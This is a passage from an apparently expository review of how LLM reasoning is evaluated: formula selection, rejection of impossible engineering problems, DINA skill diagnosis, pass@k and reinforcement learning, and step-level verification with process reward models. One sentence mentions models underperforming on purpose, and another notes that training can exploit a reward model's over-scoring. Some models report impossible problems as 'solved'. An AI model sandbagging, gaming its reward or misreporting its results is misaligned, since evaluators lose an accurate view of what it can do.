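These percentages cover only wrong answers, so they leave out any case where DeepSeek rejected the standard formula and then used the right one. They therefore don't show that noticing the problem is useless. The model also had little choice, because it had to write a program that returns a number. Someone who knows that a rule of thumb is unreliable but has nothing better may still use it, and would normally add a caveat. A fairer test would let the model answer that it doesn't know which formula applies.

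In another experiment, models first judged whether the formula was valid and then solved the problem with a reminder of their verdict. Overall accuracy changed by less than a point, which was almost inevitable because the models had called the formula invalid in only 2% to 18% of the cases where it was invalid. The problems they did flag are more informative, and on those the reminder changed accuracy by −6 points for Qwen3.5-9B and +2.5 points for DeepSeek. Neither change is distinguishable from zero.

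Asking models to recall the relevant formulas before solving worked better for Qwen3.5-9B, which gained 11 points on the invalid problems. This suggests that it had some of the replacements but did not use them without the prompt. The older Qwen3-8B gained only about one point.

A smaller test on 17 mechanisms most clearly separates not knowing a formula from failing to choose it. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 23% of the invalid problems right without help, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% with only the right formula. So making the formulas available added 31 points, and removing the need to choose among them added another 43. Part of the second gain may come from having less text to read, but most of it probably reflects difficulty in choosing. This design is easy to copy in other fields, and it tests selection better than supplying only one formula does.

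### Giving a model the start of a solution

Passing over a method that fits is also a selection error. To test for this, an evaluator can change a problem's setting while keeping the original method valid. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this with all 1,051 problems set in the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates between 1938 and 2024.

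The problems were changed in two ways. The first only renamed quantities, such as by calling a volume "surfacearea". The second rewrote the problem so that the answer changed but the same proof plan still worked. In one small example of the second kind, the original problem asks for the smallest positive n for which 617n and 943n leave the same remainder when divided by 18. The difference is 326n, and 326 leaves a remainder of 2, so 2n must be a multiple of 18 and n is 9. The rewritten version uses 73n, 293n and division by 24. The same steps show that 4n must be a multiple of 24, so n is 6.

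Across 18 models, the rewritten problems lowered accuracy by a median of about 10 points, far more than renaming did. But much of this drop probably occurred because many of the rewritten problems were harder. An AI judge that wasn't shown the models' results rated 487 of them as harder than the originals. On the 537 pairs it rated as equally difficult, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points, compared with at most 2 for renaming.

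Hao and colleagues then retested four models on the problems that each had solved in the original form but failed after a change. They sometimes included the opening of an expert's solution in the prompt, cut at its first equation and with anything that gave away the answer removed.

| Kind of change | Solved on a second attempt without help | Solved with the expert opening |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities renamed | 23% to 27% | 35% to 44% |
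| Problem rewritten, same plan | 16% | 23% |

The range in the first row covers four styles of renaming. About a quarter of those failures disappeared when the model tried again, so they were probably slips. Giving the model the expert opening fixed another 12 to 19 points' worth. A similar opening from the model's own earlier solution didn't help significantly, so the expert's plan probably helped, not just having text to continue from.

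For the rewritten problems, the gain was about 7 points, which was not statistically significant. Hao and colleagues conclude that expert openings fix failures after renaming but not after rewriting. The evidence that they don't fix failures after rewriting is weak. The opening turned 15 wrong answers into right ones and 6 right answers into wrong ones, which is too few cases to rule out a useful effect. It's safer to conclude that openings helped less with rewritten problems, and that most models that failed one needed more than a hint about how to begin.

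Here the familiar plan still works, but the model fails to carry it through in a new setting. In the carbon dioxide problem, the model keeps using a familiar method after it has stopped working. A single "robustness" score would combine these two failures, although a reminder to check assumptions could help only with the one in the carbon dioxide problem.

### Problems with no solution

Sometimes no method fits because the problem describes something impossible, and the right response is to reject it. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Shaoliang Yang and Jun Wang tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version made impossible by changing one value or assumption, such as a load heavier than the beam could carry or a disk spinning faster than its bursting speed. Two independent solvers checked every answer, and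 a third confirmed the flaws in three of the five problem families.

Yang and Wang didn't tell the model in the prompt that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with either "solved" or "cannot solve", and they counted a reply as a rejection if the model chose "cannot solve" or withheld an answer.

The valid twins were essential for interpreting rejections. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rejected 14 of the valid problems, and its only stated reason was that the calculation was too difficult to do by hand. Its rejection of 10 of the 30 impossible problems is therefore weak evidence that it can spot flaws.

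One pair describes a loaded beam resting on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. The loads make the left end lift by 3.49 mm. In the valid twin a gauge shows this, and in the impossible twin the gauge shows the end moving down by 2.84 mm. Four models responded to the impossible twin in four ways:

| Model | What it did with the gauge reading | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Worked out that the end lifts and pointed out the contradiction | Cannot solve |
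| Claude Fable 5.1 | Pointed out the contradiction, set the reading aside and solved the rest | Solved |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Took the reading as proof that the end stays down | Solved |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Built its answer on the reading without checking it | Solved |

The last three replies all count as missed rejections, but they have different causes. Haiku 4.5 didn't examine the flaw, and it failed in this way on 21 of the 30 impossible problems. Sonnet 5 looked at the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion, as it did on 14 of the 30. Fable 5.1 understood the problem but gave a misleading status.

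### Noticing a flaw without rejecting the problem

The more recent models typically failed in the same way as Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, all made by Anthropic, failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 combined replies. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model solved a corrected version of the problem and reported "solved".

The failure here is in reporting the impossibility rather than noticing it, and how much it matters depends on who reads the reply. An engineer who reads Fable 5.1's answer learns that the gauge reading must be wrong and gets a correct analysis of the beam, which may be more useful than a bare refusal. Software that checks only the status will record an impossible problem as solved. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, so even a program that read the whole structured part of the answer would have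 missed it.

These 12 replies may not generalise far. Eight of them concern the beam on the bed, where ignoring one bad gauge reading is natural. AI raters, not engineers, decided whether a reply had stated the flaw, although numerical checks supported their judgement about which replies solved a corrected problem.

A model that notices a flaw doesn't always correct it sensibly, either. The older Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of its misses, and in five of those it still gave numbers for the impossible state. That is closer to what DeepSeek did when it called a formula invalid and used it anyway.

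The three recent models also noticed flaws less often in simpler problems. On 20 pairs that each tested a single topic, they missed 23 rejections in 60 replies, and only 11 of those replies stated the flaw. The two sets had different kinds of flaws, so they aren't strictly comparable. But a model may well check less carefully when a problem looks routine, even if it does well on hard problems.

If the fault lies in reporting, a better reporting format should reduce it. Yang and Wang tested this by replacing the label "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. Some improvement was to be expected, because "cannot solve" is an awkward label for a model to use when it has just solved a corrected version of the problem. Opus 5's rejections rose from 12 out of 30 to all 30, and Opus 4.8's rose from 9 to 30. In most of its earlier misses, Opus 4.8 had not stated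 the flaw, so the new format probably prompted models to look for flaws as well as to report them.

The new format also lowered scores on the valid twins. Opus 4.8 solved 19 instead of 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 instead of 29. If a pair counts as a success only when the model solves the valid twin and rejects the impossible one, Opus 5 rose from 12 successes to 30, but Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26 to 25. An evaluator who scored only the impossible problems would have seen both models improve.

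Rejection rates can also change when the prompt stays the same. Opus 5 made 23, 26 and 29 rejections in three earlier runs, then 12 when the original test was repeated about a day later. It still solved nearly as many valid twins as before. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model it was serving or whether the results vary that much. Either way, one run is a poor basis for ranking two models.

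On the simpler problems, Yang and Wang also told models to check for flaws and offered the "flawed" status. All 13 models they tested this way rejected more impossible problems, and Opus 5 went from rejecting 8 of 20 to 17. Warnings helped far less in the test by Ran and colleagues, probably because a model that notices the formula fails must still come up with the logarithm to solve the carbon dioxide problem, whereas it can reject an impossible problem just by noticing the flaw and reporting it.

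## Repeating the question and estimating slips

Since a language model samples its answers, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and compare the results. If a model is asked for 62 − 37 and answers 25 nine times and 24 once, the 24 was probably a slip. If it answers 35 all ten times, it is probably following a wrong rule, and asking again won't help. If it answers 25 once and gives nine different wrong answers, it may have a method that it rarely uses, or the correct answer may have been luck.

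These readings are tentative, because identical wrong answers can also come from a misleading phrase in the question or a fault in the answer key. Identical answers mean little if the evaluator has set the model always to choose the most probable token, since it will then answer almost the same way every time. Scattered errors don't guarantee that the model has the method either. Brown and VanLehn's pupils improvised differently from day to day around a single missing step. Changing the numbers as well as repeating the question helps. For example, a model that guessed 25 correctly will probably not also guess the answer to 63 − 29.

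### The DINA model

Psychologists who design school tests weigh a mixture of right and wrong answers with a formula from the DINA model, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (Shang, Erosheva and Xu, 2021) describes the model's use on a test in which 536 middle-school pupils subtracted fractions. The 20 problems drew on eight skills, such as finding a common denominator, and a table listed which skills each problem needed. The "and" means that a pupil needs all the skills listed for a problem.

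The model gives each problem two numbers, a slip rate s and a guess rate g:

- A pupil with every skill the problem needs answers correctly with probability 1 − s.
- A pupil who lacks at least one of them answers correctly with probability g.

A "slip" here is any wrong answer from someone who has the skills, so s includes the errors of someone who misreads the question the same way every time.

Suppose a model that has a skill slips with probability s = 0.1, and a model that lacks it guesses right with probability g = 0.2. A model answers ten questions that need the skill, and the evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that the model has the skill or lacks it. A right answer is 4.5 times as likely from a model with the skill as from one without it (0.9 ÷ 0.2), and a wrong answer is 8 times as likely from a model without it (0.8 ÷ 0.1). After r right answers out of ten, the odds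 that the model has the skill are therefore 4.5^r ÷ 8^(10 − r). With seven right answers, the odds are 73 to 1.

| Right answers out of 10 | Probability that the model has the skill |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 5.3% |
| 6 | 67.0% |
| 7 | 98.6% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% |

Two more right answers raise the probability from 5% to nearly 99%. This probability also depends heavily on the slip rate. If s were 0.3 instead of 0.1, five right answers would give 80% instead of 5%. An evaluator therefore needs a good estimate of how often the model slips, for example from similar questions where it clearly has the method.

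### When the formula misleads

The calculation multiplies the evidence from each answer, which is valid only if the errors are independent once we know whether the model has the skill. Ten attempts at the same question usually don't meet this condition. Suppose a model can subtract, but an ambiguous word makes it use the wrong number every time. The formula would give odds of more than a billion to one against the model being able to subtract. But the ten errors have one cause, so they should count as about one error, which leaves an 11% chance that the model can subtract.

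Right answers can be correlated too. A pupil who always borrows from the leftmost column could get ten two-column sums right, and the formula would then favour mastery by more than three million to one. An evaluator would learn more from one three-column sum than from another hundred two-column sums. For the same number of attempts, a few tries at each of several varied questions usually reveal more about a method than many tries at one.

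The assumption that a system either has a skill or lacks it causes a different problem. A model with a 60% chance of getting each question right has a 37% chance of scoring five or less on a ten-question test, in which case the formula gives it at most a 5% probability of having the skill. It also has a 38% chance of scoring seven or more, in which case the formula gives at least 98.6%. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model and confidently reach opposite conclusions. Although the model is neither a master nor a guesser, a longer test would lead both evaluators to conclude that it has the skill, because 60% is slightly closer to a master's success rate than to a guesser's.

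Shang and colleagues deal with this by giving each skill a mastery score d between 0 and 1. For a problem that needs one skill, the probability of a right answer becomes d(1 − s) + (1 − d)g, so a 60% success rate corresponds to a score of 0.57. Their version fitted the fractions test and an English test better, and it could change the conclusion about which skills a pupil had mastered. Partial mastery seems to describe a system that samples its answers naturally enough, but we can't tell from a score of 0.57 whether the model reaches a sound method on only some attempts or has a method that covers only some of the questions.

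### Skill profiles of language models

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted the DINA model to the results of 2,765 language models on 903 of the hardest problems in MATH. Nobody had listed the skills these problems need, so they grouped the problems by the similarity of their text and solutions, which gave 28 skills. They then used the language models' results to revise which skills were assigned to each problem. For example, one problem about the distance from a point to a curve started out under "range of functions", and the fitted DINA model added "solve equations".

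They estimate that a model lacking a needed skill got a problem right 15% of the time on average, and that a model with all the needed skills got it right only about half the time. (The paper gives 0.53 but is inconsistent about whether this is the chance of success or of a slip.) At these rates, a wrong answer lowers the odds of mastery by less than half, whereas in the worked example it divided them by eight.

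Failing half the time is also too often to be a slip in the ordinary sense. More likely, the skills are defined too broadly, so a model can count as able to "solve equations" and still lack the method for a particular equation. The models' average mastery ranked them almost exactly as their plain scores did, with a correlation of 0.96, so any benefit of estimating mastery must come from the estimates for separate skills. DeepSeek's models averaged a mastery of 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but 0.20 for vector operations.

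Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used repeated answers in *From Scores to Skills*, a study of finance questions. They tested 30 models on 70 concepts from China's accountancy exam, with three questions for each concept and ten answers to each question. Their statistical method, inspired by DINA, estimates hidden strengths for each model but does not produce separate slip and guess rates.

Its results are hard to interpret. One version of GLM4 got 63% of the answers right and mastered 40 concepts, while a version of ByteDance's Doubao got 84% right and mastered 34. Three questions are very few for judging a concept. The researchers also used a setting that made the answers unusually random, and limited each answer to 64 tokens, which leaves almost no room to work through a problem.

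A check of two concepts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to lack showed that it had answered all six questions wrong. Five auditing experts mostly agreed about which concepts the questions tested, which supports the questions' labels. However, Claude might have answered some of the questions correctly if it had been given space to work them out.

### Solving a problem at least once

Most research on repeated attempts uses a simpler measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

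Pass@k can separate models that score the same on a single attempt. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@10 is 99.9% for the first and still 50% for the second. The first needs to become more reliable, while the second may be missing methods.

Even 64 failures in a row don't show that a model can never solve a problem. At 95% confidence, they rule out only success rates above about 4.6%, the value of p for which (1 − p)^64 = 0.05. A model that solves the problem once in 50 attempts on average would still fail 64 times in a row more than a quarter of the time. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failed attempts, so 256 failures in a row lower it to about 1.2%. It applies only to the question, wording and settings tested. A model may also underperform on purpose,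 in which case no number of failures would show what it can do.

Successes can also mislead, because a model that makes many attempts can guess the right answer by luck. Answers in the American AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore read the working behind some rare successes. Of 25 school-level problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On the AIME, the figure was five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. Luck therefore explained few of these successes, though the sample was small.

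### Whether reinforcement learning adds methods

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models, called base models, overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing methods more reliable without adding new ones. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, raised the model's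 score at every number of attempts.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this result. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain it for a common training method that scores each attempt against others at the same problem:

score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

A correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, the right attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes whatever the right ones did more likely. If all eight fail, every score is 0 (the actual formula adds a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero), and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training can therefore reinforce a rare success, but only if one occurs.

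Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average across five models. They then ran three rounds in which they found the problems at the edge of a model's reach, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and continued with reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. They present this as reinforcement learning going beyond the base model, but because the teacher supplied solutions, the result fits equally well with the view that new methods have to come from outside the model.

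A more recent experiment makes it harder to treat pass@k as the limit of what training contributed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a small base model, Qwen3-4B, write solutions to 120 AIME problems. Wherever its most probable next token differed from the trained model's, which happened at about 4% of tokens, they inserted the trained model's choice.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
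|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

In the first two columns of results, the trained model's lead disappears by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues also found. But the base model with borrowed tokens did as well as the trained model on a single attempt and clearly better on 256, so the trained model's choices were useful on problems that it didn't solve by itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its own solutions had become less varied. The combination's 5.9-point lead over the plain base model is less certain and could be due to chance. The combination needs both models running at every step, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic tool.

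If changing one token in 25 nearly doubles a model's score, the model could probably already carry out most of the steps and was choosing badly at a few points. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its score on one attempt from 10.0% to 13.2%, though that gain isn't much larger than the variation between runs, which was about two points. Imitating the trained model's habits didn't always help, since forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set points, as if to check its work, cut its score to 4.5%.

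Some researchers think that reinforcement learning can add methods by combining old ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 40 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with (3 + 5) × (7 − 2). After reinforcement learning alone, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and with arrangements of brackets they had not practised. Park and colleagues argue that pass@k does not reveal this kind of progress. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar gain from training on pairs of linked problems. A small model trained this way scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% after training on single problems.

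Other results are less encouraging. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from chains of two linked problems to chains of three to five, but only if the model had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it could solve the individual problems. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed both, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

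Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a new method. It is unclear, for example, whether someone who can add and multiply already has the method for a puzzle that needs both. It is also not obvious how often a model must succeed before we say it has a method. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so they restrict their claim to practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. A developer may reasonably say that a model with one success in 1,000 has the method, because training can build on it, but the method is of little use to someone who asks only once.

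### Training on problems a model never solves

Ran and colleagues studied this question one formula at a time, using the atmospheric and environmental problems in which a standard formula stops being valid. Before training, they sampled 64 answers to each of 20 problems for every mechanism, or 1,280 answers per mechanism. Qwen3-8B produced no correct answers for 14 of the mechanisms, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B produced none for 5. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to at least 50% in only 3 of these 19 cases.

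For Qwen3-8B, the success rate before training was a good guide to what it would learn:

| Success rate before training | Mechanisms learned |
|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 6 of 32 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 10 of 14 |
| 2% to 10% | 7 of 9 |
| Over 10% | 10 of 10 |

This is roughly what the scoring formula predicts. With eight attempts at a problem, the chance of getting a mix of right and wrong answers is about 4% when the success rate is 0.5%, and 57% when it is 10%. The pattern was less regular for Qwen3.5-9B, which learned four of the nine mechanisms in its lowest group. Qwen3-8B was trained for another 200 steps on eight mechanisms it had failed to learn, and it still learned none of them. For seven of the eight, it produced no rewarded answer in about 8,500 tries at each.

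Some of the rare successes were coincidences. The models answered by writing programs, so Ran and colleagues could rerun each successful program with new numbers. Only about half still gave the right answer. This could happen because the test accepts errors of up to 5%. Suppose a model calculates the warming effect of carbon dioxide by multiplying 5.35 by the rise in concentration and dividing by the average of the old and new concentrations. For a doubling from 280 to 560 parts per million, it gets 3.57, which passes because the correct value is 3.71. For a rise from 280 to 1,120, it gets 6.42 instead of 7.42 and fails. An evaluator who saw only the first answer might mistake it for a rare use of the right method, but could easily catch the error by changing the numbers.

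After receiving worked examples, Qwen3-8B learned some of the mechanisms it had failed to learn through reinforcement learning alone. Ran and colleagues took 17 of these mechanisms, which the model rarely or never solved, and randomly assigned each one 0, 1, 2 or 4 worked examples before reinforcement learning began. The examples were programs that the same model had written when the prompt contained the correct formula. They raised final accuracy by 61 points. With two training runs per mechanism, the model learned 16 of the 26 cases with examples and none of the 8 without.

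Most of the improvement came after the examples, during reinforcement learning. With a single example, accuracy was 3% before reinforcement learning and 55% after it. The example seems to have enabled the model to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then made success much more reliable. A repetition with another model, Ministral 3 8B, produced a 50-point gain, but the experiment was too small to be conclusive, and the model learned one of the three comparison mechanisms without any examples.

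Training on a sentence that stated the formula, instead of a program that used it, had no clear effect. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) describes a similar difference on scientific programming tasks. Written procedures in the prompt helped a model with 27 billion parameters but barely helped one with 9 billion. The smaller model improved when it trained on solutions the larger one had written using those procedures. A model that fails an open-book test may therefore be unable to turn a description into steps, even if it could learn the steps from examples.

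In their last training experiment, Ran and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as its own teacher on seven mechanisms that it had never solved unaided but could solve when given the formula. A frozen copy of the model, with the formula in its prompt, guided the learning model token by token, while the learning model saw only the plain problem. Accuracy rose from 0 to 71%, but it stayed at 0 when the teacher had no formula or one for a different mechanism, so the content of the formula mattered. The model could evidently carry out these calculations from the start but had failed to produce the formula.

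It is still unclear whether the network lacked the formula or contained it but couldn't retrieve it, as Ran and colleagues caution. Training that supplies a formula could either add it or make it easier to retrieve, and the scores would rise in both cases. A long run of failures can't settle the question either, because it only puts an upper bound on how often the model produces the formula under the conditions tested.

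Reinforcement learning also changed the errors that remained. Before training, 30% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on the problems where the standard formula fails matched that formula's value, and afterwards 75% did. The two figures cover different sets of mechanisms, because the model learned some of them during training, so they don't show that any particular error became more persistent. The model also became slightly worse at judging whether the standard formula was valid for the mechanisms it had learned to solve, which its higher scores don't reveal.

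## Checking written reasoning step by step

Counting right and wrong answers doesn't show how the model reached them, however many attempts are counted. Most current models write out their reasoning, so an evaluator can also check it line by line for the point where it fails, which is called step-level verification. This can reveal that a right answer rests on a bad argument, or trace a wrong answer to a single step. Models write far too much for people to read, so other models now do most of this checking.

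### Marking steps instead of answers

The idea of checking each step came from training, where a developer can reward a model for its final answers (outcome supervision) or give it feedback on each reasoning step (process supervision). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. All steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

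A model trained only on final answers had a faulty step in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 3.8% for a model given process feedback throughout. Their final-answer error rates were much closer, at 16.6% and 12.9%, so marking only the answers would have hidden most of the difference.

These percentages depend heavily on who did the marking. Each is an average over two raters, who often disagreed even though the problems were grade-school arithmetic. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if a solution counts as faulty only when both raters found an error, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough.

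*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used the harder competition problems in MATH and far more labels. Annotators marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make good use of the annotators' time, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that their current checking model rated highly despite a wrong answer.

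Both groups counted more than false statements as errors. Uesato and colleagues also told annotators to mark a step if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it, and Lightman and colleagues gave a negative label to steps that were "incorrect or unreasonable". These rules let annotators mark a selection error at the step where the model chooses a method that can't work. The model may then write several true statements before a false one, so annotators who marked only false statements would place the error later or miss it.

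### How a process reward model scores a solution

A process reward model is a language model trained on such labels to estimate, after each step, the probability that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on each solution only up to the first incorrect step, which kept labelling costs low and made the comparison with outcome supervision fair.

Ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Others take the lowest score. Suppose one solution has four steps that score 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.97, and another has 20 steps that all score 0.97. The products are almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.54, because 20 slightly uncertain steps lower the product about as much as one doubtful step. The lowest scores are 0.60 and 0.97, so the second method clearly favours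 the longer solution. For diagnosis, the separate scores are more useful than either combined score, because they show that only the first solution has a step that stands out.

Lightman and colleagues had a model write many solutions to each of 500 problems and used the process reward model to select the best one. The selected solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. On questions from recent exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. These results are good evidence that step scores help to find right answers, but weaker evidence that the scores for individual steps are accurate, because they checked only the final answers.

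### Labels from repeated completions

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps automatically. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the procedure. A model finishes the solution several times from the step being checked, and that step's label depends on how many of the completions reach the known answer. A binary search can find the first bad step without testing every step.

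This procedure estimates how likely the model is to reach the correct answer from that point on, not whether the step is valid. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight completions and counted a step as correct if at least one of them reached the answer. Suppose a step is valid, but the problem is so hard that the model finishes it correctly only 10% of the time. The valid step is labeled incorrect if all eight completions fail, which has probability 0.9^8, or about 43%. Now suppose a step is wrong, but the model notices and repairs the mistake in 20% of its completions. The wrong step is labeled correct if at least one of the eight succeeds, which has probability 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83%.

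Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on labels from three sources. They tested each model on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on flawed and sound solutions, so a model can't score well by approving everything. They also had each model choose the best of eight solutions, as Lightman and colleagues had done.

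| Source of the labels | Training samples | Score for finding the first error | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels found errors best, with less than a third of the data. The human labels were for different solutions, so the first two rows are a fairer comparison, and of those two, the model trained on the judge's labels found errors better. The order is reversed in the last column, but the differences are tiny, and taking the most common answer did better than all three models, at 66.2%. A reward model can evidently become good at guessing which answer is right without becoming good at finding errors.

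Several published reward models seem to have this problem. Four of them gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. When the answer was right but a step was wrong, Zhang and colleagues' best model found the first error 58% of the time, while every reward model built by others found it less than half the time. They built their model using only the examples where the completions and a judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the data. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also describes this kind of filtering as an improvement, but notes that labels from completions remain tied to the final answer.

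Small models reach right answers through flawed reasoning often enough to matter for training, because rewarding only final answers reinforces that reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude judge solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with the right answer. In one example, coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams include a counterfeit of unknown weight, and the question is how few weighings can identify it. The solution begins by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5. The two sides would be unequal even if every coin were good, so the deductions that follow have no basis, but the final answer of two weighings is correct.

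If a process reward model's scores are used directly as the reward, the model in training can produce unusual solutions that the reward model scores too highly, and then learn to produce more of them. Ye and colleagues therefore used the step scores only to discard solutions. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the solutions with right answers removed 66% of those with flawed working. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the step scores were only a modest guide to which solutions were flawed.

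### Hard2Verify

Newer models write long proofs in which the errors are much harder to find. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking their 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong. A verifier, meaning the model that does the checking, has three tasks:

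- **Every step:** decide whether each step is correct.
- **Whole solution:** decide whether the solution is free of errors, which follows from the verdicts on the steps.
- **First error:** name the first wrong step, or report that there is none.

A step that builds on an earlier mistake is marked wrong even if it follows perfectly from it, and a true claim gets no credit without enough justification. Olympiad judges mark this way, but it makes the labels harder to use for diagnosis. If a model makes one mistake at step 4 of a ten-step proof and every later step depends on it, seven steps are marked wrong because of a single error. The model may also have been able to supply a missing justification easily if asked.

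Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers and scored them with the same kind of harmonic mean as ProcessBench. Random guessing at yes-or-no verdicts would score 50.

| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
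| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The weak verifiers approved nearly everything. Llama's scores imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps but caught only one wrong step in ten. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best reward model that Zhang and colleagues built, scored 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 here. A verifier that works well on ordinary competition problems may therefore be nearly useless on harder ones.

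Even GPT-5 was much better at judging whether a solution contained an error than at finding the first one. Having GPT-5 mark every step and then taking the first one it rejected raised its score from 69.7 to 75.7, probably because this made it check each step more closely. Some weaker verifiers got worse with this approach.

Pandit and colleagues also report that checking is easier than solving, because GPT-5, Gemini and Claude usually judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had got right. This comparison overstates the models' skill at checking. If 60% of a model's steps are correct and it approves every step, 60% of its verdicts are right without any checking, so any skill at checking would raise the share of correct verdicts above the share of correct steps.

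*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores. On the task of marking every step, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the benchmark's own prompt, about the same as GPT-5. With a more detailed prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps.

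Repeating the check can catch many of these missed errors. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b each scored below 70 on their own, but reached 82.3 after comparing and debating their findings, at about a sixth of the cost of one pass by Opus. Most of the benefit came from collecting every error that any copy found. A majority vote worked badly because the copies seldom flagged the same step. A single report of no errors is therefore weak evidence that a solution is sound.

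### Whether smaller models can check proofs

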